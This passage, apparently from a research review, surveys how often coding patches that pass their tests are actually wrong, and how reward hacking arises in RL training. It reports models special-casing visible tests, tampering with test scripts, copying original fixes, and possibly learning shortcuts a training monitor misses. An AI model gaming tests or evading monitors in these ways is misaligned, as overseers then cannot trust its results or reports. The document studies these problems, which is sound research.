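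Varying the tests is harder for a large software project. New inputs are useful only if they trigger the fault and something can supply the right outputs. In the Django case, thousands of new web addresses would not expose the bad patch unless some contained an encoded apostrophe. If developers already have a large pool of tests and can run all of them, doing so is better than running a random selection, because the full pool catches the wrong program every time.

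### Wrong answers that look right

Errors in an answer key are also repeatable, and some of the evidence about them comes from larger models. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked a set of supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems, written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Earlier work had reported that models could learn surprisingly well from this set, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of its answers were right. They removed these and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems, rewarding it only when it matched a wrong answer.

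The model finished 8.5 to 10 points behind one trained on correct answers, depending on the benchmark. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. The damage increased steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all were. The "forward" correction by Cai and colleagues, which had worked well against random errors, did not repair the damage even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rate.

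They attribute the loss to a "confirmation bias loop". Since the wrong answers came from the model itself, it found them easily and earned 149% more reward on average than with the correct answer key. It then had little reason to look for other solutions. The trained model still did better than the original on its first attempt at a problem. But when it could make several attempts, its success rate was up to 6.1 points lower than the original's, so training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

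Replacing the key with random answers was even worse, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started. This is consistent with the earlier finding that random errors are mild, because in the experiments with random flips, correct answers still passed more often than wrong ones. Here, each problem had one fixed wrong answer, so a correct solution never earned a reward. The comparison does count against any simple claim that plausible errors are the most dangerous. Conditional advantage may explain the difference, since a plausible wrong answer often follows from mostly sound reasoning and a random number does not.

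### From arithmetic to code

Egashira and colleagues' case is weakened by how little their errors resemble those in real software tests. They planted each error by hand in a simple arithmetic task, using triggers such as the word "python", and their main models were small. Model size alone probably does not explain the results, because they saw the same delays, plateaus and collapse in OLMo3-32B, in shorter runs of 250 steps. A bigger difference is that their triggers worked on every problem, while a gap in a real test suite usually affects one task. For example, a model that learns to leave `urlize()` unchanged gains nothing on the next issue in another project.

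*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, draws a similar distinction. It concludes that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. False positives that the model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Repeatable errors tied to particular problems tend to lower accuracy gradually or have a limited effect, and the survey places Zhu and Kang's work and Zhang's work in this group.

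Zhang's experiment on short Python tasks is the closest test of this view with real code, and it shows no sign of a model learning to exploit gaps in the tests. In the task where weak tests rewarded the most wrong code, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so the model had not settled on a single wrong program that passed. In 800-step runs with two other small models, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow either. Nothing would therefore have made J fall as it did in the arithmetic experiments.

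Zhu and Kang studied a task closer to programming, in which a model translates a question into a database query and is rewarded if the query returns the same result as a reference query. They corrected 372 of 600 training examples from a widely used dataset and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower, which shows that natural, repeatable errors can seriously harm large models. But a wrong reference query rejects correct answers as well as accepting wrong ones, so the experiment does not show how much of the harm came from false positives.

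The argument applies most directly to habits that work across many coding tasks, such as special-casing the tests or tampering with the script that runs them. Such a habit is much like the "python" trigger, since it earns the reward whatever the task and replaces the work the model should be learning to do. How much this matters for training on whole software projects is still unclear. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the test suites used for such tasks but no studies of how errors in those suites affect training. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

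## The view that no fixed test suite lasts as models improve

Alibaba's Qwen Team take a more pessimistic view in *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026). They argue that every verifier is only a proxy for what people want. Training pushes the model towards whatever the proxy rewards, so the gap between the reward and the real goal widens as the model improves. They conclude that no fixed reward function can stay effective and that developers have to keep rebuilding the verifier.

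The Qwen Team's view goes further than the argument about repeatable errors. In the arithmetic experiments, the researchers planted a known flaw, which a perfect verifier would have removed. The Qwen Team expects a stronger model to find flaws that nobody had thought of, so repairing the known ones is not enough.

A fixed reward can also stop being useful without any cheating, because once every rollout in a group passes, even flawless tests provide no training signal. The Qwen Team calls this saturation, and adding harder tasks is a fairly simple remedy. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, adds harder tasks throughout training, but it also reports that its model found more sophisticated workarounds as it improved.

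### Why tests capture only part of what people want

The Qwen Team judge verifiers on scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A scalable verifier can score a very large number of attempts with few resources. A faithful one gives high scores only to work the user would want, and a robust one keeps doing so while a model trains against it. The team see combining all three as the central difficulty. For example, careful human review of every patch would be more faithful than running tests but far less scalable.

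Tests scale well, but the Qwen Team thinks they cover only a small part of what people intend. People rarely spell out everything they want, and a test can check only what somebody thought to write down. One patch may fix the cause of a bug and another merely hide its symptoms, yet both can pass and earn the same reward. In the online discussion of *The Verification Horizon*, a reply to a reader, apparently from its authors, adds that intent often becomes clear only when a model violates it. Each new exploit then shows developers something the verifier left out.

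The team also studied 125,528 conversations between engineers at the company and a coding assistant. After the opening request, 20% of the engineers' replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive. Most complaints were about code that did not work, but about 6% were about changes the engineer had not asked for, which a test suite could easily miss. Training a model away from the behavior users rejected raised its score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data. User feedback was therefore useful even for tasks graded by tests.

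### Filtering out mismatched tests

Some of the gap between tests and intent is visible before training starts. The Qwen Team built an AI judge that receives the task description, the test script, the reference patch and a working copy of the project in which it can run commands. The judge rates how clear the instructions are and decides whether the tests match them, require more than the instructions do, or accept incomplete solutions.

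In one example, the entire instruction was "do-while loop", but the tests also required two operators it never mentioned. This kind of mismatch leads mainly to false negatives. In another, the reported problem was that a physics package failed to load when an optional component was missing, but the tests checked unrelated physics calculations. Such tests can reward a patch that does nothing about the loading failure.

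The team compared the judge's decisions with human labels. The judge's best F1 score for whether the tests matched the instructions was about 81%. F1 combines the share of a judge's detections that are right with the share of real cases it detects. If those two shares were equal, about a fifth of the judge's detections would be wrong, and it would miss about a fifth of the real cases.

The Qwen Team report that better reward signals improved their models, both in reinforcement learning and in fine-tuning on selected solutions. A filter of this kind is an obvious way to improve the signal, since it removes tasks that would teach the wrong thing from the first step. But it is applied to a test suite before the model in training has written any programs for it, so it cannot catch every gap the model might later find.

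### Which shortcuts went with passing

The Qwen Team had already closed several known leaks, such as traces of the original fix in the project's history. They then searched the models' rollouts for seven kinds of suspect behavior and compared the pass rate of rollouts containing each kind with the overall rate of 60.0%.

Models overfit to visible tests in 30% of rollouts, but only 51.6% of those rollouts passed. This category includes special-casing and milder behavior. In one example, a model repairing a date library noticed which settings the visible tests used and added a separate branch for them. Rollouts that involved tampering with the tests or the system that runs them also had a below-average pass rate. Models retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of rollouts, but 72.3% of those passed.

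Overfitting has a low pass rate but can still account for a large share of passes. If 30% of rollouts contain overfitting and 51.6% of those pass, they make up about 15.5 of every 60 passes, or roughly a quarter, compared with only about 5% for retrieved solutions. Training rewarded all the overfitted patches that passed, though not all of them were wrong.

We also can't infer from these figures which behavior GRPO would reinforce, because GRPO compares rollouts on the same task and the table pools different tasks. Suppose a model passes 80% of the time on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, and fitting its code to the visible tests raises its pass rate on hard tasks to 45%. If it does this only on hard tasks, rollouts with this behavior could pass less often than the overall average, yet the behavior could still earn a positive advantage on those tasks.

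### Training with a monitor

The Qwen Team added a second check alongside the tests to deal with shortcuts that emerge during training. An AI monitor reads the full record of each rollout, including the commands the model ran, the files it opened and its use of the network, and compares it with a list of suspect patterns. Most of these patterns involve finding the original fix instead of working one out. A match reduces the reward.

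The team updates the list as the model changes. After each stretch of training, it samples recent rollouts, favoring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. An AI reviewer searches them for new shortcuts, and any that recur go on the list for the next stretch.

The team had already tried to solve the problem. Its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes new shortcuts that appeared late in training and a rule that blocked them. With the rule in place, manual inspection showed that reward hacking was "effectively eliminated". A few months later, *The Verification Horizon* argued that protections built into the environment cannot be enough on their own, because the model decides how to gather information as it works.

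The team trained a model called Qwen-Turbo with and without the monitor. They evaluated both versions on SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, one covering several programming languages and the other with longer tasks. In the table, flagged passes triggered the monitor and clean passes did not. The column for all passes is the sum of the two.

| Benchmark | Monitor used in training | All passes | Flagged passes | Clean passes |
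|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 77.84% | 41.35% | 36.49% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 65.68% | 0.70% | 64.98% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | No | 74.49% | 23.76% | 50.73% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Yes | 67.17% | 0.84% | 66.33% |
| SWE-bench Pro | No | 54.04% | 20.61% | 33.43% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Yes | 50.40% | 0.13% | 50.27% |
| Average | No | 68.79% | 28.57% | 40.22% |
| Average | Yes | 61.09% | 0.56% | 60.53% |

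On average, training with the monitor almost eliminated flagged passes and raised clean passes by about 20 points. But the total pass rate fell by nearly 8 points, so a developer looking only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. Late in that model's training, the share of clean passes dropped sharply, even though the ordinary pass rate could remain high.

The increase in clean passes equals more than 70% of the decrease in flagged ones. This suggests that the unmonitored model often looked up fixes for problems it could have learned to solve, presumably because looking them up was easier.

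The experiment is less direct evidence about weak tests, because even perfect tests would accept a correct fix the model had copied. The monitor also mainly checks how a model gets information, so a wrong patch that the model wrote without cheating, such as the Django one that left `urlize()` unchanged, would count as a clean pass.

### A monitor that also defines success

One objection to this comparison is that the same monitor was used to train the model and to decide which passes were clean. The model could have stopped taking shortcuts or learned to take ones the monitor misses, and either would reduce flagged passes and increase clean ones. The comparison may also understate the unmonitored model's ability, because it counts every flagged pass as a failure even if the model could have solved the task without a shortcut.

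The Qwen Team's main answer is to update the monitor regularly. Their reviewer also examines passing rollouts that the monitor did not flag, so it may catch disguised shortcuts. That helps, but the reviewer is another AI system and its findings feed the same monitor, so both could miss the same shortcuts. The fall in the total pass rate is perhaps better evidence that the model took fewer shortcuts, because a model that had only hidden them should have kept most of the passes they produced. Still, the size of the improvement would be more certain if a separate evaluator had confirmed it, or if both models had attempted the tasks without access to existing fixes.

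Work outside coding shows why a separate evaluator matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with an AI grader checking each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models, which played no part in training, graded the same answers. When the training grader was weak, its scores kept rising while the panel's leveled off. By the end of training on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 65% of the grader's newly awarded credits, up from 39% near the start.

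### Changing the verifier or strengthening it

The same experiments count against the strongest form of the Qwen Team's claim. With a better grader, also fixed, the panel rejected only 15% to 21% of newly credited medical criteria, and that share did not rise during training, so a strong fixed verifier lasted well enough in these runs. But Mahmoud and colleagues also found that judges who saw no list of criteria preferred the original model to the trained one. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, because the criteria mostly rewarded answers for what they included. The weakness here was in the criteria the verifier applied, and the Qwen Team say much the same of tests.

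In *Code-A1*, a direct test with code, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and another to write tests that expose errors in them. The test writer sees each program before it writes the tests, and a known correct solution supplies the right outputs. In one case, a program that mishandled repeated numbers passed the human-written tests, and the test writer learned to try inputs with many repeats.

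Models trained this way averaged 0.35 to 1.01 points higher across three benchmarks than models trained on fixed human-written tests. For the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers also tried a fixed set of tests from the trained test writer.

| Tests used to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human-written, fixed | 56.23 |
| Written by the trained test writer, fixed | 56.75 |
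| Written by a test writer that trained alongside the model | 56.95 |

The fixed version kept about 70% of an already small gain, so improving the tests apparently mattered more than continually changing them. But the main runs lasted only 111 steps, which may be too short for a fixed suite to become inadequate. The method also needs a correct solution to every problem, so it can test a known goal more thoroughly but cannot find requirements people forgot to specify.

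Repeated updates seem to help when the verifier is a model of human preferences. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining such a model on fresh feedback tended to reduce exploitation with each round, although the performance gains shrank.

The Qwen Team also tried more flexible verifiers. For web pages, judges that only looked at code and screenshots encouraged models to write longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the finished page avoided this. For whole software projects, an AI evaluator drew up a checklist from the specification and wrote its own tests for each attempt. Early versions of this evaluator often just read the code and approved programs that looked plausible but did not work.

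These evaluators also make many mistakes. The strongest one, based on Claude Opus 4.7, picked the best of up to four versions of a project 70.4% of the time. The team judged these choices by each project's original tests, so a fixed suite was still the standard of correctness. In a fine-tuning experiment, training on 9,139 solutions that an evaluator had approved produced a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number chosen at random. Using all 19,050 solutions without the evaluator produced a slightly higher score, 24.8, but took more training.

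The disagreement among the three views depends on four questions. The first is how often a patch that passes its tests is wrong, because even if false rewards only slow learning, they slow it a lot when they are common. The second is whether stronger tests can catch those patches or whether too much of what people want can't be tested. The third is whether training on stronger tests produces better models, as it clearly should if false rewards limit how good a model can get. The fourth is whether models exploit weak tests more as they become more capable or train for longer, as they must for the Qwen Team's argument to hold.

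## How often a patch that passes its tests is wrong

Published estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong range from about one in twenty to more than one in three. They cover different patches and use different definitions of "wrong", which explains much of the range.

### Comparing patches by eye

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reported an early, high figure, attributing 78 of 251 passing patches (31.08%) to weak tests. SWE-agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4, had written the patches for the full SWE-bench, and all 251 passed every test. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the reference patch and settled disagreements by discussion. Among those 78 patches, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete and 9 changed different files or functions from the reference patch. Another 82 patches solved issues whose text or comments already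 contained the answer, but that is a separate problem, since code copied from an issue may still work.

Aleithan (2025), a master's thesis at York University covering the same 251 patches, lowered the figure to 24.70%. The number of incorrect patches fell from 32 to 19, and the other two groups hardly changed. For the 112 passing patches from SWE-bench Verified, the figure fell from 22% to 17%. The patches and tests were the same both times, so the revision shows how much this method depends on the reader's judgment.

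One of the examples shows how hard it is to judge whether a patch is wrong. A patch that lets Django reverse an ordered set appears to do the same thing as the reference patch, but both versions describe it as incorrect. The reason they give is that it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the reference patch reverses the dictionary itself. In Python, however, reversing a dictionary gives its keys in reverse order. A patch that changes a different file from the reference patch isn't necessarily wrong either.

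### Running passing patches beside the reference patch

Wang and colleagues examined 877 passing patches that three AI tools had written for SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's test files, including those that the original pull request had left unchanged. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference patch passed. They excluded tests that gave inconsistent results or only checked coding style.

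By this standard, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) were wrong. One changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, apparently in a way that Django's existing decoder could not read. The 7.8% figure is probably the most reliable available, because the developers wrote the tests themselves and their own fix passes them. It is also an underestimate, because a project's full test suite still misses many mistakes.

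To find more of them, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that searches for differences in behavior between two patches. It works in four steps:

1. It skips any patch that is identical to the reference patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests and records how they reach the code that either patch changed. It then selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code, preferring those with the shortest route to it.
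3. For each function, it gives a language model both patches, the surrounding code and examples of how existing tests use the function. The model writes tests meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other. If a test fails with both, the model has two chances to repair it.
4. It discards tests that reach the changed code by some other route, then runs the rest 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

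PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. The developers' full test suite had caught only 45 of these.

A patch can behave differently from the reference patch and still be correct, because an issue leaves many details open and the reference patch settles them in just one way. Wang and colleagues therefore inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. In one undecided case, the issue was that Matplotlib, a plotting library, could not save certain figures to a file. The AI-written patch fixed this, but a reloaded figure no longer had a link to its drawing area, whereas with the reference patch it did. The issue doesn't specify whether a reloaded figure should have that link.

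Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the issue but broke something else, and another six solved it only for some inputs.

The estimate for all passing patches extrapolates from this sample, in which 22 of 77 patches (28.6%) were wrong. At that rate, about 74 of the 260 patches would be wrong. Another 23 failed the full test suite although PatchDiff detected no difference, which brings the total to about 97, or 11% of the 877 passing patches. Removing them would lower the three tools' average score of about 58% by 6.4 points according to the body of the paper, or 6.2 according to its abstract.

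This calculation treats every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

### Testing against the task description

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to settle such cases automatically, starting from the task description. An AI agent lists what the description requires, looks for requirements that a passing patch may violate, and writes tests for them. A test counts against the patch only if the reference solution passes it, the patch fails it, and a second AI agent agrees that the description requires the tested behavior. The second agent makes this judgment without using the reference solution, so a patch should not lose its pass merely for differing from it.

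Researchers examined 4,487 passing attempts by recent models, including Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five benchmarks and rejected 1,545, or 34.4%. In one task, the tests checked that a compressed file was smaller than another file, but not that it could be opened. Gemini's code cut the file short to meet the size limit, which left it unusable.

The 34.4% rate is three times the earlier estimate, but that doesn't necessarily mean newer models make more mistakes than the tools in the PatchDiff study. PatchDiff used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, while TestJack's agents can explore the project and plan their tests around each patch. Some of the five benchmarks also contain much longer tasks, and a patch fails if it violates even one requirement. If a task had 20 requirements and each patch had a 98% chance of meeting each one, about a third of patches would violate at least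 one, though many of those would be nearly right. The result also relies on AI agents to decide what a description implies, which Wang and colleagues often could not decide.

### What maintainers would merge

A patch can do everything the issue asks and still be too badly written for a project to accept. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), where "PRs" means pull requests. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

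Going by METR's published averages, maintainers would have merged only about 37% of the passing patches. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had actually merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR corrects for this by dividing the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68, which raises 37% to about 55%. As a share of all tasks attempted, the average gap between passing the tests and passing review was 34.9 percentage points before the correction and 24.2 after it. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even with the correction.

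Not all of the rejected patches are wrong. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and one option was code quality, which covers verbose code and code that ignores the project's conventions. Only patches that failed to fix the issue, contained bugs or broke other code count as false positives here. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus produced fewer patches that failed the tests and more that passed but fell short only on quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models'.

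The functional failure rate must therefore be lower than the overall rejection rate. The quality complaints still support the Qwen Team's argument that tests capture only part of what people want.

The study's conditions were also unusual because the maintainers had no automated checks to help them and the models could not revise their work after feedback, which human contributors normally do. METR warns against reading the result as a fixed limit on what the models can do.

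### Correct patches that fail

METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI found far more such errors in the same benchmark, mainly because it examined problems that models were failing.

For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct patch doesn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. Another 5.1% had other problems.

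One task required changing Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams use type information. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task never mentions that name, so a patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three issues in a mathematics library. The tests cover all three issues, though the task description covers only one.

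The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, and hard tasks are more likely to have faulty tests, as the Qwen Team also found. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in SWE-Gym, an open collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. In a sample of 512 tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved.

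Still, 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) were flawed, which is at least 16% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, which now looks too low.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks.

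OpenAI lists four causes. Three mostly make correct patches fail: tests that are too strict, descriptions that leave out requirements the tests enforce, and misleading descriptions. The fourth, low-coverage tests, lets incomplete patches pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark, low coverage was the problem the engineers named most often, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't include wrong patches that passed.

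The benchmark's maintainers then reviewed all 731 tasks, repairing 391 and removing 89, or 66% in total (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). The largest group, 247 tasks, had problems in the grading setup or the software environment. In 141, the tests required something that the description did not state. Weak tests were the main problem in only 34. One of those tasks was to add a cache, which stores results for reuse, but the tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

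The share of "broken" tasks in a single benchmark can be 27%, 34% or 66%, depending on who counts and what they include. None of these figures measures the share of passing patches that are wrong. If a strict test rejects correct patches unless they use a particular function name, the patches that pass may all be right.

### Wrong patches in training data

Zhang and colleagues also measured false positives in SWE-Gym, which is more relevant to training. They removed or repaired tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes, then collected 1,854 different passing patches that their 9-billion-parameter model had written for the remaining tasks in one training set.

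Two language models from different companies evaluated each patch without access to the tests or the reference patch. A patch counted as wrong only if both models classified it as incorrect and a script confirmed that it broke something that had worked before and that the developers' fix left alone. The script had to give the same output with the original code as with the reference patch, but a different output with the patch being judged. For instance, one patch to Pandas, a data analysis library, passed every test but ignored an option that users can set.

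By this standard, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong. Another 37.3% were undecided, and both models considered the rest correct. Two of the researchers then checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, without knowing the verdicts. One agreed on 10 and the other on 12. If those agreement rates held for all the patches counted as wrong, the rate would be about 17% to 21%. But the standard also leaves out patches that only partly fix the issue, so the true rate could be higher than 26%.

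Wrong patches were also common among the passes on easy tasks. In SWE-Gym, they made up between 19% and 36% of the passes, regardless of how many of the model's eight attempts at a task passed. If the false positive rate were constant, as in the earlier example, they would be rare among the passes on easy tasks.

Passing patches can be wrong equally often on easy and hard tasks only if the false positive rate, the share of wrong patches that pass, is much higher on easy tasks. Suppose 26% of the passing patches are wrong on every task. On a hard task where one attempt in eight passes, about 9% of all attempts are correct, 3% are wrong but pass, and 88% fail, so the false positive rate is about 4%. On an easy task where seven in eight pass, about 65% are correct, 23% are wrong but pass, and 12% fail, so the false positive rate is about 65%. A likely reason for the higher rate is that the wrong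 patches a model writes for an easy task are nearly right, and the tests seldom catch near misses.

These rates would also change how much weak tests slow training. Under the equation from Rad and colleagues, which treats the errors as random, early progress on the harder task would take about 1.2 times as long as it would with perfect tests, and early progress on the easier task about twice as long. Weak tests could therefore hinder perfecting a skill more than acquiring it, the opposite of what a constant false positive rate implies.

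*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found a much lower rate in data that had already been used to train a model. The data came from SWE-smith, a collection of tasks with deliberately planted bugs. Its developers fine-tuned a coding model on thousands of recorded attempts, kept because their patches passed the tests. Rajan took 873 of these patches, each for a different task and none identical to the original fix. For each patch, an AI model wrote a script that ran the patch and the original fix on the same inputs.

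The two gave different results on at least one input in 60.7% of cases. In 19.4%, they differed on a case the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed this group and judged that 60 patches, or 6.9% of the total, were wrong. It considered most of the others harmless, often because they differed only in something like the order of the results. A second model's review put the range at 6.4% to 10.5%. In R2E-Gym, another public training set, the rate was 5.4% of 485 patches. No person checked these verdicts.

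One of the wrong patches checked for the random numbers the test would use and returned answers from a prepared table. This clear case of special-casing passed the tests and entered the training data.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared directly

The table lists the main estimates with the standard behind each.

| Study | Passing patches examined | What counts as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
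| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 from SWE-bench | Researchers find it incorrect, incomplete or in the wrong place | 31%, later 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from SWE-bench Verified | It fails a developers' test that the reference patch passes | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | As above, or researchers are certain that a difference in behavior is an error | 11% (estimate) |
| METR | 265 from SWE-bench Verified | A maintainer would not merge it | Roughly half, after correction |
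| Yao and colleagues | 4,487 from five benchmarks | It fails a new test of something the description requires | 34% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,854 from SWE-Gym | Two AI models reject it and it breaks something that worked | 26% |
| Rajan | 873 from SWE-smith | It differs from the original fix on a case in the issue and an AI model finds it wrong | 7% |

Rajan's results show how much the error rate can depend on the standard for calling a patch wrong. Of 873 patches, 61% are wrong if any difference counts, 19% if only a difference on a case in the issue counts, and 7% if only a difference that a reviewer considers an error counts.

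Standards based on the reference patch can reject valid alternatives. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified, but 53 of its 500 expanded test suites required behavior specific to the reference patch and had to be corrected. Standards based on human judgment are less consistent when reviewers disagree. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers assessing each patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches. Wu and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of how researchers validate patches and chose not to combine their error rates into a single figure.

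The rate also depends on whether a study counts tasks or patches. OpenAI counted flawed tasks, while most of the other studies counted wrong patches. In SWE-Gym, 26% of passing patches were wrong, but 52% of the tasks with any passing patch had at least one that was wrong. A task with weak tests might also produce no false rewards, if the model solves it correctly every time.

The two audits of training data found different rates, 26% and 7%, partly because they counted different errors. Zhang and colleagues counted patches that broke something the original code did correctly, while Rajan counted patches that gave a wrong result on a case in the issue. Each audit left out many of the errors the other counted, so both rates are probably too low. The planted bugs in SWE-smith may also be easier to fix cleanly than real ones, although the similar rate in R2E-Gym, which uses real changes to projects,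 suggests that this isn't the main reason for the gap.

### What the audits imply for private training tasks

AI companies rarely publish the tasks they train on, so outsiders can't measure how often those tasks reward wrong patches. But the audits show that the usual way of making tasks from merged pull requests, which Alibaba also uses, produces these errors. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) explains that the tests in pull requests are often loose because the people who write them already have the fix and want to make sure it keeps working. They have little reason to think about the wrong patches someone else might write. *Arctic-SWE* examined open training tasks that had already passed the standard checks and rejected 10,361 of them, 9,379 because of their tests.

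The rate in a private collection could be higher than in a benchmark, because engineers screened every task in SWE-bench Verified by hand, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of tasks. It could also be lower, because a company can add tests, discard suspicious tasks or commission new ones, and has a strong financial reason to do so. Without such work, a rate between a tenth and a third is a reasonable guess for tasks built from pull requests, based on the results from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym.

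The rate also probably changes during training, and most of these audits examined patches by models that had already finished training.

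## Whether stronger repository tests can catch the wrong patches

Researchers first strengthened tests on small coding problems. In 2023, a method called EvalPlus gave HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems, up to 80 times as many tests. A language model wrote some new inputs, and a program made many more by altering them, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list. Rules filtered out invalid inputs, and a reference solution supplied the correct outputs. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that pass rates fell by 15% to 20%.

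EvalPlus tests short functions that take an input and return an output. It does not apply directly to a whole software project, where a fix may change several files that depend on others. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, point out that EvalPlus could not determine where in the project to put a new test.

### Writing more tests from the issue

UTBoost (June 2025) uses GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. It works in four steps:

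1. The model receives the issue, the developers' tests and a list of the project's files, and picks three files where new tests might belong.
2. It narrows the choice to particular functions or classes, and then to particular lines.
3. It writes new tests for that place. It does this 61 times, mostly at settings that make its output more varied.
4. UTBoost runs the new tests on the reference patch and on AI-written patches that passed the original tests. If the results differ, two of the researchers decide whether the original tests were insufficient.

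One task was to make Seaborn, a plotting library, fit curves to data with missing values. The developers' test covered only data with gaps in both the x and y values. UTBoost added a case with gaps in x alone, and a patch from an IBM agent stopped with an error on that case.

Yu and colleagues found insufficient tests in 36 tasks, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified. For those 26 tasks, agents had produced 584 patches that passed the original tests, but 92 of them (about 16%) failed the tests Yu and colleagues added. The 93 developers who screened SWE-bench Verified had missed these gaps.

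Some other wrong patches passed because the grading program misread the test results. The program searches the log the tests print, and when the entry for a Django test ran over two lines, it recorded a line of description as the test's name. Correcting such errors exposed 79 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified, nearly as many as the new tests did. Adding tests would not have solved this problem, because the program could misread their results too.

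### Creating wrong patches that pass

*SWE-ABS* (March 2026, later presented at the machine learning conference ICML) gives the test writer more information. GPT-5 sees the reference patch as well as the issue and the developers' tests. The first stage tries to test all the code that the patch affects:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests, including tests of unusual cases.
2. It reviews them and loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
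3. A program traces which lines supply values to the changed code or use values from it, within the same function or class.
4. GPT-5 adds tests for any of those lines that the existing tests never run.

A test can run a faulty line without checking its result, so the second stage looks for mistakes that the tests still miss. GPT-5 writes up to two "mutants" per task, which are patches meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the developers' tests. Three language models vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and behaves differently from the reference patch. If a wrong mutant also passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it.

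For example, one task was to make Astropy, an astronomy library, ignore capitalization when reading a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value. A mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed because the developers' tests used only the first two.

The table shows what each part added on SWE-bench Verified.

| Tests in use | Tasks with newly rejected patches | Average fall in agents' scores, in points |
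|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first tests | 190 | 10.34 |
| Plus tests for code not yet run | 198 | 11.30 |
| Plus tests against mutants | 251 | 14.56 |

About 70% of the effect came from the first row, in which a strong model simply wrote tests while able to see the reference patch. The mutants accounted for about another 20%.

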